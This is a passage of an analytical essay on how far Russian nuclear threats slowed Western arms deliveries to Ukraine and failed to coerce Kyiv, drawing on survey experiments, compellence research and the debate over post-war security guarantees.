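The low level of American aid under Trump is hard to explain if restraint was mainly due to Russian threats. Desyatnikov argues that the threats constrained Biden but had failed to intimidate Trump as of late October 2025. By then Trump had largely replaced donated weapons with sales to European allies, who passed them on to Ukraine. If he was not intimidated, something else was keeping American aid low. Allison reads Trump differently and expects Trump to remain highly sensitive to Russian talk of nuclear weapons. Allison notes that after Medvedev posted a threat at the end of July 2025, Trump responded by saying he had moved two nuclear submarines closer to Russia.

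Other decisions are hard to explain without fear of escalation. A shortage of ATACMS was a reason to withhold the missiles, but not to secretly alter HIMARS launchers so that they could not fire them. The limits on where Ukraine could aim are stronger evidence, because Ukraine already had the rockets and the crews. Letting it fire at Russian troops massing across the border from Kharkiv would have required almost no further resources from Washington. Officials later argued that scarce missiles were more useful against Crimea and that Russian aircraft had moved out of range. Those arguments have some force for ATACMS and distant airfields, but not for ordinary rockets and troops a few kilometres over the border.

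Training explains much more of the delay for jets than for missiles. The first F-16s arrived about a year after approval, while Ukraine fired Storm Shadow in the same month that Britain announced it and ATACMS within about a month of approval. Nearly all the wait for missiles came before the political decision, so either fear or a shortage must account for most of it.

German public opinion was a further obstacle. Polling by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 44 percent of Germans wanted more military support for Ukraine and 47 percent did not. Only 36 percent favoured sending Taurus missiles, although 45 percent thought Ukraine should be able to hit targets inside Russia with Western weapons. So some Germans accepted the strikes that made Taurus controversial but did not favour sending it, perhaps because they worried about Germany's own part in the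 war or about the cost.

Even where fear of escalation clearly caused a delay, the feared escalation may not have been nuclear. American officials also worried about Russian attacks on bases in Europe and about a conventional war with Russia. Chyba finds that Russia's fear of nuclear weapons is hard to separate from its fear of a major war, and the same is true of NATO's. Russia's nuclear weapons would have made Western governments cautious even if Putin had never mentioned them, so his threats must have had less effect than his arsenal.

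### Did the threats succeed?

In *Russia's Failed Nuclear Coercion Against Ukraine* (Arndt, Horovitz and Onderco, 2023), "failed" refers to Russia's attempt to coerce Kyiv. In autumn 2022, Russia tried to use nuclear rhetoric to make Ukraine submit, or at least to limit what Ukrainian forces did. The failure of that attempt does not show whether similar rhetoric made Washington hesitate over missiles, and the threats could still have worked well on Ukraine's patrons.

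Allison judges Russia's nuclear threats by their effect on Ukraine's patrons and finds a partial success. The threats helped keep NATO forces out of the war and slowed some deliveries, but governments kept raising their aid and paid more attention to Russia's nuclear deployments than to its speeches. He argues that Washington was too cautious from early 2023, largely because Russia did so little as Ukraine struck Crimea and then Russia itself. Much of that evidence was not yet available in early 2023, when the crisis over Kherson was only months old. Allison himself cites a RAND report from that year that judged further deliberate Russian nuclear escalation highly plausible.

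Allison also suggests that Biden may have aimed to keep Ukraine from clearly losing rather than to help it win. That aim would explain some of the slow deliveries even if no particular threat worked, because it required less aid. But Biden may have limited his aim because he feared what Russia would do if it were losing.

Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, thinks Russia's nuclear threats did much more. In his Chatham House report *Russian nuclear intimidation* (2023), he argues that they kept working even after Russia had toned them down, and that their clearest success was deterring the United States and its allies from giving Ukraine "war-winning" support. The report relies heavily on leaders' statements. Scholz, for instance, repeatedly cited the danger of a third world war as a reason for limiting aid. Giles thinks Moscow learned from such statements that even implausible threats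 worked.

Public statements like these are better evidence than guesses about motive, though leaders may give the reason their voters will accept most easily. Giles is less convincing on the size of the danger. He finds reports that Russian officers discussed a nuclear strike in autumn 2022 mildly reassuring, because no strike followed and he concludes that they rejected the idea. They may instead have reserved it for a disaster that never came.

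Idarand agrees that Western governments drew red lines for themselves and that this harmed Ukraine. He concludes that nuclear signals affected which weapons Ukraine received, when and on what conditions, but did not stop most of them from eventually being delivered. The same view was still common in 2026, when a commentary in Real Clear Defense argued that Putin's threats had served their purpose even though American officials saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture.

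Analysts often call this self-deterrence, meaning more restraint than the threat warrants. How much restraint was warranted depends on how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons, which nobody has measured. Calling the West self-deterred therefore assumes that the risk was low, which is the point in dispute. The term fits best where a government held back from a step over which Russia had made no serious nuclear threat.

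It is unclear how often Russia made nuclear threats over arms deliveries. According to Lavikainen, its implicit nuclear threats were mainly meant to keep NATO out of the war and only secondarily to restrain military aid. But the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Fear and Laughing on Russia's Nuclear Blackmail Attempts in Ukraine* mentions strong indications that Russia also made nuclear threats in private to dissuade governments from sending long-range weapons, combat aircraft and some armoured vehicles. If so, the public record understates the pressure on officials, and some of what looks like self-deterrence was a response to Russian threats.

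### The defence of gradual aid

In *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), the Canadian political scientist Janice Gross Stein is more sympathetic to Washington's caution and describes American policy as "learning by doing". The invasion had destroyed the rules that had governed relations between Washington and Moscow for five decades, and officials had no recent experience of managing a nuclear crisis in Europe. They could not calculate where Russia would escalate, but they could learn from its reaction to each step.

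On this view, sending weapons in small steps matters more than the weapons themselves, because a patron that sends everything at once learns whether it has gone too far only when it can no longer stop. A policy brief from Queen's University in Canada also defends restraint, arguing that two Russian attempts at nuclear brinkmanship mostly failed because the allies responded firmly while trying to calm the situation.

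Biden's officials also argued that critics overrated the weapons. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, said in September 2024 that no single capability would be decisive. Later that year Jake Sullivan said that Ukraine's Abrams units were short of soldiers because the tank was not very useful in this war, as the American military had predicted. Both men were defending their own decisions, but the Abrams did prove vulnerable to drones. If a weapon adds little, a small added risk is enough to justify withholding it.

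Stein's argument explains the small size of the steps better than the long gaps between them. Russia's most dramatic reaction to a Western decision, the Oreshnik launch, came within four days. Yet 16 months passed between Ukraine's first use of HIMARS and its first use of ATACMS, and more than five between the exception for Kharkiv and permission to strike deeper. Some Russian responses do take longer. Officials spent a year on the new nuclear doctrine, and sabotage in Europe built up gradually. But a government that was waiting only to see how Russia reacted could have moved faster.

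### What survey experiments add

Unlike the history of the war, surveys can isolate the effect of a threat, because researchers can change the threat and keep everything else the same. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read an ambiguous warning from Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one version humans controlled the launch, and in another an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

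| Sample | Effect of an explicit threat compared with an ambiguous one | Effect of automation compared with human control |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | The share who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35% to 56%; support for NATO strikes fell from 54% to 45% | The estimated chance of nuclear use was 12 points higher; strong opposition to strikes was 20% instead of 11% |
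| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | The threat was again more believable and reduced support | The threat was more believable, but the effect on support was not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | The average estimated chance of nuclear use rose from 34% to about 39%; support for strikes fell by 13 points when the threat was automated | There was no clear effect on the estimated chance, but support was 9 points lower |

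Weeks after the survey of members of Parliament, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter support for Ukraine. The experiment suggests that at least some of his colleagues could be swayed. But on average, the members surveyed still leaned towards supporting the strikes, even though they put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at more than a third. Few governments would knowingly run such a risk, so the answers probably show the direction of the effect better than they show what these politicians would do in a real crisis.

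The scenario also differs from the decisions about Ukraine. Britain has a treaty obligation to help defend Estonia, and the forbidden act was NATO firing directly on Russian troops. Sending missiles to Ukraine is a smaller provocation, which should make a nuclear threat less believable, but Britain has less reason to accept risk for a country it has not promised to defend. The effect of a nuclear threat on arms deliveries could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect in the experiment.

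The experiment also had no group that read no threat, so it measures how much an explicit threat adds to a vague one, not the whole effect of threatening. A chronology of the war's first three years, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *Our work has been featured in Ukraine*, shows that Russia mainly tried to make escalation seem more likely and made few explicit coercive threats. Judging by the British results, these vaguer threats were less effective than explicit ones would have been, but they left Putin freer to back down.

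Germans who believe Russia's nuclear threats are much less willing to send Ukraine modern weapons. Belief in the threats may reduce their support, though people who already dislike sending arms may also be more ready to believe the threats. Either way, a chancellor who wants to send Taurus missiles has to persuade voters who are afraid, so some of the political obstacles to aid may result indirectly from nuclear fear.

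### Whether a crossed red line proves a bluff

Zelensky and many Western commentators argued that Russia's red lines were fictitious because Ukraine and its patrons had crossed so many of them safely. A simple calculation appears to support this. Suppose that an official starts with a 20 percent belief that Russia's threats are serious. A serious Russia responds to half of all crossings, and a bluffing Russia never responds. After *n* crossings without a response, the official should believe that Russia is serious with probability

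(0.2 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8)

One crossing that draws no response lowers the belief from 20 percent to 11 percent, and three lower it to 3 percent. On these assumptions, the patrons should have lost most of their fear by the end of 2022.

The figure of one half is questionable because the patrons first crossed the lines they judged safest. They moved in small steps, often after months of public discussion that gave Russia time to prepare. Even a Russia that was serious about its most important limits might have let nearly all of these steps pass. The table compares the original assumption with one in which a serious Russia responds to only 5 percent of such cautious crossings.

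| Crossings without a response | Belief that Russia is serious, if it would respond to 50% | Belief that Russia is serious, if it would respond to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 13% |

The official on the right has learned very little from the three crossings. Suppose the patrons now consider a much bolder step, one that a serious Russia would respond to half the time. The official on the left puts the chance of a response at 1.5 percent, and the official on the right puts it at about 9 percent. Both have watched the same events, and they disagree only about how dangerous the earlier steps were.

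Both columns also assume that Russia is either serious about all its threats or bluffing about all of them. Putin could easily have been bluffing about tanks but serious about the loss of Crimea, in which case sending any number of tanks would reveal little about Crimea. The calculation also depends on what counts as a response. If the Oreshnik launch counts, the official should conclude that Russia is certainly serious, because the calculation assumes that a bluffing Russia never responds. One conventional missile fired at Ukraine plainly does not justify that certainty.

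Some crossings of Russia's red lines are more informative because Ukraine's backers did not choose them. Ukraine invaded the Kursk region without telling its backers beforehand, attacked radars that warn Russia of nuclear missiles, and later destroyed strategic bombers. Cautious Western governments would probably not have approved any of these as a safe next step, so Russia's failure to use nuclear weapons in response is better evidence of restraint than its acceptance of another shipment of armoured vehicles. However, Ukraine also chose its targets, and Russia's restraint towards Ukraine does not show how it would treat a country that sent its own troops to fight.

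Research on nuclear coercion in general has similar problems. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both believers in nuclear compellence and skeptics have paid too little attention to strategic selection. Governments choose which threats to make and which to provoke, so the crises scholars can count are not a representative sample. For example, if a threat scared an opponent out of ever acting, there may be no crisis to study.

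Selection is also a problem for defenders of caution. A patron that holds back never finds out whether the step would have been safe. If Germany never sends Taurus missiles, defenders of caution can credit it for Russia's restraint, although Russia might have done nothing even if Germany had sent them.

### What faster deliveries might have changed

Allison makes the strongest claim about the harm done by the delay, arguing that American caution in 2023 and 2024 let Russia turn the conflict into a war of attrition, which favours the larger country. He would have preferred a rule proposed by the British analyst Robin Niblett, under which Western aid would have grown the further Russian forces advanced, giving Russia a reason to stop.

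Ukraine's best opportunity probably came in autumn 2022, between Russia's defeat near Kharkiv and the arrival of most of its newly mobilised soldiers. Over the following months Russia laid minefields and dug several lines of trenches across the south, which Ukraine's counter-offensive failed to break through in summer 2023. Western tanks would have been far more useful before those defences existed. To deliver them in time, governments would have needed to decide by about early summer 2022, when few people expected Ukraine to attack on a large scale by September.

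But a faster Ukrainian advance in autumn 2022 could also have caused the Russian collapse that American intelligence linked to nuclear use. In the formula V > Δp × C, the value of the weapons and the risk of sending them would have risen together. Critics who say that Ukraine could have won in 2022 and that the nuclear danger was negligible therefore need to show that both were true at the same time. They may be right, since Russia withdrew from Kherson without using nuclear weapons, but its army left intact rather than collapsing.

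ATACMS is a more limited and more testable example. In June 2023 Russian attack helicopters, many of them flying from Berdiansk on the Sea of Azov, destroyed Ukrainian armoured vehicles that had got stuck in minefields. When Ukraine first fired ATACMS that October, it hit the airfields at Berdiansk and Luhansk and said it had destroyed nine helicopters. If the missiles had arrived in May, Russia would probably have lost some of those helicopters before the counter-offensive or moved them further away, and Ukraine would have lost fewer vehicles. Ukraine would still have had to cross the minefields with newly formed brigades and little air cover, so an outright breakthrough seems doubtful.

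Delivering F-16s earlier would probably have changed less. The first ones arrived in small numbers, and Ukraine used them mostly to shoot down drones and cruise missiles. Russian air defences and longer-range fighters would have kept them away from much of the front in 2023 as well. A few more jets could have protected some cities and power stations, but they would not have decided the land war.

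Russia would also have adapted sooner if the weapons had arrived sooner. It moved its ammunition depots when HIMARS arrived and its ships when Storm Shadow arrived, so part of the benefit of any new weapon lasted only a few months. This is a reason to have sent many missiles at once, before Russia could disperse its aircraft and supplies, rather than a handful early. Ukraine's patrons needed larger stocks to do that, and deciding in early 2022 to expand production might have helped Ukraine more than a bolder decision about any single weapon.

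Ukraine's shortage of soldiers also limited what faster aid could have done. The country did not lower the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 until April 2024, when many front-line brigades were already badly short of infantry. More artillery earlier would have saved some of the soldiers Ukraine had lost by then, but tanks and missiles could not hold trenches without infantry.

Fear of escalation almost certainly delayed permission for Ukraine to fire into Russia and contributed to the delay in sending long-range missiles. It mattered much less to the supply of shells, and hardly at all to the congressional block. Earlier missiles would very probably have increased Russian losses. It is uncertain whether they would have changed the front line much, and saying whether they would have ended the war is little better than guessing.

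Experts tend to be too sure of such judgements. Chyba cites a study in which almost 1,900 national security officials from NATO allies and partner countries answered questions about international security and said how confident they were. When they called a statement 100 percent certain to be true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Researchers could check those answers, but to check how much of the delay was due to nuclear fear, they would need the patrons' records of each decision and the Kremlin's records of how it would have responded.

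## What the threats failed to get from Ukraine

Russia's nuclear threats slowed some Western arms deliveries, but they did not make Ukraine surrender, accept neutrality or cede land. Russia holds about a fifth of the country, and outside Crimea, its army had to fight for nearly all of that land. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front every day, estimated in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* that Ukraine had won back more than half of what Russia had seized since 2022.

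### What Russia demanded of Kyiv

On the first day of the full-scale invasion, Putin told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. He said his aims were the "demilitarisation" and "denazification" of the country, which implied a new government. In talks that spring, Russia asked Ukraine to accept permanent neutrality, limit its army to about 85,000 and recognise Russia's claims to Crimea and the Donbas. In June 2024, Putin offered a ceasefire if Ukraine withdrew from all four regions Russia had annexed, including two regional capitals that Russia did not hold, and gave up joining NATO.

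A 28-point peace plan that American and Russian envoys drafted in autumn 2025 would have given Russia the rest of the Donetsk region and capped Ukraine's army at 600,000. ISW called it "full capitulation to Russia's original war demands" in Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 20, 2025* (2025). A year later Russia had not softened its terms. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov ruled out even "quasi-NATO membership" for Ukraine, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026). By early December 2026 Ukraine had accepted none of these packages.

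Kyiv did become more willing to accept neutrality. In March 2022 its negotiators offered to stay out of alliances in return for international guarantees, and in December 2025 Zelensky again offered to drop Ukraine's bid to join NATO on similar terms. Nuclear threats are a poor explanation for either offer. Russian troops were on the edge of Kyiv when Ukraine made the first one, and by the time of the second, Washington was pressing for a deal and several NATO members did not want Ukraine to join.

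Russia never publicly threatened Kyiv with a nuclear strike unless it handed over a particular place by a particular date. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, an earlier draft of their study, Downes and Glaser (2024) define a nuclear compellent threat as a demand to change the status quo, backed by an open or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon. They found only ten such threats since 1945 and described a Russian one over Ukraine as something Putin might still try. Putin came closest with his September 2022 warning over the regions he was annexing. Ukraine could have heeded it only by halting its offensive and withdrawing from those regions.

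### Red lines that Ukraine crossed

Ukraine did not halt. Kyiv's city authorities stocked evacuation centres with iodine tablets, and the army kept advancing.

| Date | What Ukraine did | How Russia responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2022 | Retook Lyman, in the Donetsk region, a day after Russia annexed it | Retreated; the Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, called for low-yield nuclear weapons |
| 8 October 2022 | Blew up part of the road bridge between Russia and Crimea | Fired more than 80 missiles at Ukrainian cities and power stations two days later |
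| 6 August 2024 | Invaded the Kursk region and by its own count took about 1,300 square kilometres | Counter-attacked with conventional forces and some 11,000 North Koreans, and retook nearly all of it by spring 2025 |
| 1 June 2025 | Sent 117 drones against strategic bombers at several air bases | Attended peace talks the next day, then launched over 400 drones and about 40 missiles on 6 June |

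In July 2022 Medvedev threatened Ukraine's leaders with a swift "Judgement Day" if they attacked Crimea. The next month explosions wrecked several Russian aircraft at the Saky air base there, and Ukraine went on to hit the peninsula hundreds of times.

The attack on the bombers came closest to meeting Russia's written conditions for nuclear use. Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near the bases, one of which was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Kyiv claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps ten destroyed. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on facilities if losing them would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Russia could reasonably conclude that the attack did not meet this condition, because most of its warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles. But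 it could also have claimed that the condition was met if it had wanted an excuse to use nuclear weapons.

By late 2026 Ukraine was striking over a much larger area. In November it crippled the Crimean bridge shortly before Putin met Trump and Xi, and monitoring channels soon reported another hit, on the railway section. Russian missiles then struck three bridges in Kyiv, which the Ukrainian news site vlasti.net, summarising the Financial Times, described as revenge. Critical Threats, citing Ukrainian officials, reports that on 22 November seven Ukrainian naval drones launched from a mother ship sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* near Benghazi in Libya. The drones also hit a cargo ship that Russia used for military transport.

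Russia's military response was conventional in all these cases. But Ukraine bombed Crimea without landing an army there, so Russia's restraint is weak evidence of how it would respond to losing the peninsula.

### Why Ukraine was harder to frighten than its patrons

A threat of punishment works only if the coercing state holds the punishment back while the victim complies. Russia was already bombing Ukraine's cities, killing civilians under occupation and trying to destroy the power grid, so it had little left to threaten except nuclear weapons. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia was still intensifying its attacks in early December 2026, with three daytime strikes in a row on Kyiv and other cities.

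Ukraine also could not back down as easily as its patrons could, since giving up land would have left the residents under Russian rule and the rest of the country easier to invade again. In a poll that the Munich Security Conference published in early 2023, 89 percent of Ukrainians wanted to keep fighting even if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. A government facing such opinion had little room to yield to a threat alone, though people may be less resolute after an actual nuclear strike than when answering a poll.

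Russia also had few good targets. *The Ukraine War*, Pavel Baev's assessment from 2023 or later, rates the usefulness of nuclear weapons for winning on the Donbas battlefield as "extremely low". A rough calculation shows why. If 240,000 Ukrainian soldiers were spread evenly over a front 1,200 kilometres long and 20 kilometres deep, there would be ten per square kilometre. A weapon that killed everyone within 1.5 kilometres would cover about seven square kilometres and kill about 70 soldiers. Russia would need about 85 such weapons to clear a gap 30 kilometres wide, and its infantry would then have to advance through the ruins.

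Real armies bunch up around towns, depots and crossings, so some strikes would do far more damage than this. An army massing for a breakthrough would also be more exposed, which was Talmadge's worry about Kherson in 2022. But small drones have since made large gatherings near the front deadly for both sides. Soldiers now often hold positions in twos and threes, and spreading out this way is also the main precaution against a nuclear weapon.

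Nuclear weapons are even less useful for taking the land Putin claims, since they would contaminate it and kill people he calls Russian. The remaining option was to kill civilians to shock Ukraine into surrender, but Podvig had doubted that this would work.

### Weapons that needed no foreign permission

Ukraine got around its backers' limits on missiles by building its own. Zelensky's government set a 2025 target of 30,000 long-range drones and 3,000 cruise missiles or similar weapons. The ranges below are claims by the makers or the government.

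| Weapon | Type | Range | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liutyi | Propeller drone | 1,000 km, and more in later versions | Not published |
| FP-1 | Propeller drone with a warhead of about 60 kg | 1,600 km | About 100 a day in summer 2025 |
| Peklo | Small jet-powered missile | 700 km | About 100 in its first months, in late 2024 |
| Long Neptune | Cruise missile | 1,000 km | Not published |
| FP-5 Flamingo | Cruise missile with a warhead of 1,150 kg | 3,000 km | About one a day in August 2025; the maker was aiming for seven |

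The FP-1 costs roughly $55,000 and flies about as far as the Tomahawk, which Trump would not send, and more than five times as far as the longest-range ATACMS. But it carries only 60 kilograms of explosive, which can set fire to an oil refinery or wreck a parked aircraft but will not bring down a large bridge or break open a bunker. The Flamingo was meant for those tougher targets, but it was much harder to make in quantity.

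The target of 30,000 drones a year works out to 82 a day. Russia claimed to have shot down ten times as many, 819, in a single day in November 2026. Russia has reasons to exaggerate, and the total may include decoys and shorter-range types. Even so, Ukraine was evidently attacking with more drones than any patron had ever been willing to supply.

The campaign also covered the area between the trenches and the deep rear. In June, *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) described Russia's rate of advance as "plummeting" during its spring and summer offensive. The institute thought the war was shifting in Ukraine's favour, at least for now, but said it was too early to tell whether Ukraine could restore a war of movement.

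This independence has limits. Ukrainian factories use imported engines and electronics, European governments pay for much of the output, and planners rely on American intelligence to find targets and avoid air defences. Ukraine's backers can still withdraw this support, as Trump briefly did with intelligence in March 2025. But they would have to publicly take away help Ukraine already had, whereas under Biden the United States only had to keep refusing Ukraine's requests.

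### Threats meant to make the West restrain Ukraine

If fear does not stop Ukraine's attacks, Russia can try to frighten the governments that might make Ukraine stop. ISW reads Medvedev's November 2026 article this way. According to vlasti.net's summary, ISW argues that the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to issue nuclear threats in order to slow military aid and push Western leaders into making Ukraine end its drone and missile strikes on Russia. ISW adds that years of Ukrainian attacks and operations on Russian soil have not made nuclear use more likely.

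ISW's account of the motive is persuasive because Russia had few other ways to stop the drones. But ISW is too confident about the likelihood of a nuclear strike, since the lack of one so far does not show that the risk never rose.

Medvedev also did not create the Western doubts about the strikes, since Colby had criticised them six days before the article appeared. Russia was reinforcing an argument that had already begun in the West.

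Russia has also applied other kinds of pressure in the same indirect way. In late November 2025, its state media spread the claim that the Ukrainian front was about to collapse. ISW, in Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025), did not expect such a collapse and interpreted the claim as an attempt to coerce Ukraine and the West into granting demands that Russia could not secure by fighting.

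Even Russians who complain that their country's threats are weak tend to focus on the West rather than Ukraine. *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (Fink, Rosa-Hernandez and Overfield, 2024) compared what Russian officials, military analysts and civilian experts had written about nuclear signalling during the war. All three groups broadly agreed that the signalling had not achieved everything Russia wanted, and they were most disappointed that the West had not stopped arming Ukraine. The remedies they discussed included nuclear tests, patrols off their adversaries' coasts, and threats to strike weapons depots in NATO countries with conventional weapons.

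### The record of nuclear compellence

Ukraine's refusal fits a wider pattern. *Standoffs*, a chapter by Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. The chapter counts a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

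Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and those without them 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, as Russia does against Ukraine, the rate was 16 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann then controlled for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes, the history of conflict and shows of force. Nuclear challengers still succeeded less often, at 29 percent against 41, but the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safest reading is only that nuclear weapons did not help. Nuclear states did not take more risks either, making some military show of force in 78 percent of cases, against 74 percent for the others.

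The two authors give three reasons for this: nuclear weapons are useless for seizing things, using them would do the coercing state enormous political damage, and that state's survival is rarely at stake. The first two apply well to Ukraine, but the third is more doubtful because Putin treats the war as close to a matter of survival. The data also exclude demands between states already at war, so they apply more directly to Russia's ultimatum of December 2021 than to its later demands.

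The selection problem is a more serious objection, because the data exclude crises that never broke out. The following numbers are invented to show how much this could matter.

| | Nuclear states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Targets that give way before any threat | 60 | 10 |
| Threats | 40 | 90 |
| Successful threats | 8 | 29 |
| Success rate in the data | 20% | 32% |
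| Disputes won in all | 68 | 39 |

In this example, the rates match those in the real data even though nuclear weapons are a great advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann anticipated this problem and tested for it in three ways. They checked whether nuclear states made harder demands, and found that only 51 percent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. They analyzed high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately. They also used a model that estimates both the chance of a threat and the chance that it succeeds. None of these tests changed the result. Still, such a model can correct only for measured causes, and a quiet concession may leave no record.

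Kyle Beardsley, a reviewer in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), points out that states in a stronger position are likely to demand more. Suppose a non-nuclear state demands one province and gets it 40 percent of the time, while a nuclear state demands four and gets them 20 percent of the time. The nuclear state fails more often but gains twice as much on average. Russia demanded four regions, neutrality and a small army from Ukraine, so outright refusal was always likely.

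Downes and Glaser draw a different lesson from selection effects. They argue that states that expect to lose a crisis tend to drop out early, so those that remain are well matched, and the size of each side's arsenal no longer predicts who will win. Ukraine knew about Russia's arsenal when it chose to fight, so on their theory the outcome depends on what the two sides reveal during the crisis about how much they care.

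About three of the ten nuclear compellent threats Downes and Glaser identify plausibly worked. In 1969, the Soviet Union hinted at a nuclear attack to get China to return to talks on their disputed border, but Mao Zedong ignored the first hints. Moscow then asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and China began evacuating people and industry from its cities. In October, China agreed to talk. The threat worked only after the Chinese thought an attack was imminent, and the Soviet Union gained a meeting but no land.

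Russia has not yet combined a modest demand on Ukraine with visible preparations for a nuclear strike. Downes and Glaser think Putin might make a real nuclear demand if the war went badly enough, and that it could win at least limited concessions. The war has been going worse for him. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a newsletter on the fighting, Jomini of the West (2026) judged on 5 December with moderate confidence that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength. But a stalled offensive is much less serious for Russia than the trapped army that worried American intelligence in 2022, and Russia can stop attacking without losing what it holds.

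## What could replace an assurance: guarantees, strong armed forces or a bomb

Even if the fighting stops, Ukraine will still border the country that has invaded it twice. In an interview broadcast on 5 November 2026, Zelensky asked what would happen if Russia attacked again: "Who will do what, with what means, and when?" ABC News' *US-led peace talks for Russia and Ukraine will look at security guarantees* (2026) quotes this as his test of any guarantee.

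The Budapest Memorandum did badly by that measure. The table puts similar questions to it and to the main alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who must act | What triggers it | What is in place beforehand | How Russia could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | The signatories, at the Security Council | Aggression with nuclear weapons | Nothing | By veto |
| Istanbul draft, April 2022 | The guarantor states | An armed attack on Ukraine | Nothing, and a cap on Ukraine's army | By veto, in Russia's version |
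| American offer, 2025–26 | The US president | A large and sustained Russian attack | Ceasefire monitoring | By making troops a reason to refuse peace |
| European force | Britain, France and their partners | An attack on Ukraine or on the force | Troops, aircraft and ships | By refusing a ceasefire |
| Strong Ukrainian forces | Ukraine | Ukraine's own decision | Everything | By getting a peace deal that limits them |
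| Ukrainian bomb | Ukraine | Ukraine's own decision | Nothing until the first weapon works | By attacking first |

### The Istanbul draft of 2022

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators outlined a treaty in Istanbul on 29 March 2022, five weeks into the full-scale invasion. Ukraine would become permanently neutral, remain without nuclear weapons and host no foreign bases. In return, a group of guarantors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would defend it. After an attack, they would consult for no more than three days, then help Ukraine by closing its airspace, sending weapons or using their own forces. This commitment was more specific on paper than NATO's Article 5, which doesn't list what members must do.

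Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko, who compared the successive drafts for *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, found that Russia then changed the central clause. Its mid-April version required all the guarantors, including Russia, to agree before any of them acted, so Russia could have blocked help for Ukraine against a Russian attack. The two sides were also far apart on the size of Ukraine's forces. Russia proposed 85,000 soldiers and 342 tanks, while Ukraine proposed 250,000 soldiers and 800 tanks.

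The main obstacle in the talks was that Ukraine had not asked the United States beforehand whether it would serve as a guarantor. Biden had refused to fight Russia over Ukraine four months earlier, and the treaty would have committed his successors to do so. Some critics of the West believe that the talks nearly ended the war and that Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, wrecked them when he visited Kyiv on 9 April. His visit can't have been the whole reason they failed, because the negotiators went on exchanging drafts for days after he left.

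### An American promise modelled on Article 5

The idea of a security guarantee came back in 2025, without Russia among the guarantors. That November, Axios published a draft guarantee that accompanied the American 28-point plan. Under it, a "significant, deliberate, and sustained" Russian attack across the armistice line would count as a threat to the whole transatlantic community, and the US president would decide on a response, which could include armed force. The guarantee was to last ten years. By the end of December, Zelensky said Washington was offering fifteen and he had asked for up to fifty.

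Russia could attack in several ways without clearly meeting the trigger. A raid on one village is not sustained, and an attack by soldiers without insignia, like those in Crimea in 2014, might not look deliberate for the first few days.

Talks stopped in February 2026 because of the war with Iran and resumed in November. On 19 November Trump's envoy and son-in-law, Jared Kushner, said in Berlin that Russia was "comfortable" with guarantees modelled on Article 5, according to NV's *Russia accepts Article 5-style security guarantees for Ukraine, Kushner claims* (2026). Meduza's *Trump envoy Jared Kushner says the U.S. and Ukraine are moving closer* (2026) quotes Zelensky's reply that he was not sure the two sides understood Article 5 the same way. For him it meant American and European troops and bases in Ukraine.

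The wording of Article 5 doesn't support Zelensky, because it lets each member take whatever action it "deems necessary". Political analysts consulted by the Ukrainian magazine Focus warned of another Budapest Memorandum, since the Americans read the article as a duty to consult first about whether to intervene. That reading is close to the text. NATO's promise is believable mostly because of the joint command, defence plans, decades of exercises, and allied battalions in Poland and the Baltic states that back it up. Zelensky is right that a copy of Article 5 without any of these would leave out what Russia has most reason to fear.

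The promise also has to outlast the president who makes it. In June 2024 Biden signed a ten-year security agreement with Ukraine that provided for consultations within 24 hours of a new Russian attack. It was an executive agreement, which needs no vote in Congress, rather than a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. Nine months later Trump suspended military aid. Zelensky has asked for congressional approval, which would make the promise harder to drop, though it could not force a future president to send troops.

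Ukraine may have more support in Congress than in the White House. Vivdych (2026), in *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, recounts that when Kushner told senators in a closed briefing that Putin sees NATO as aimed at him, members of both parties reportedly answered "It is!" UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) relays a report that the administration wanted a deal by January partly because it expected the new Congress to back Ukraine more strongly, which, if true, would give Kyiv a reason to wait.

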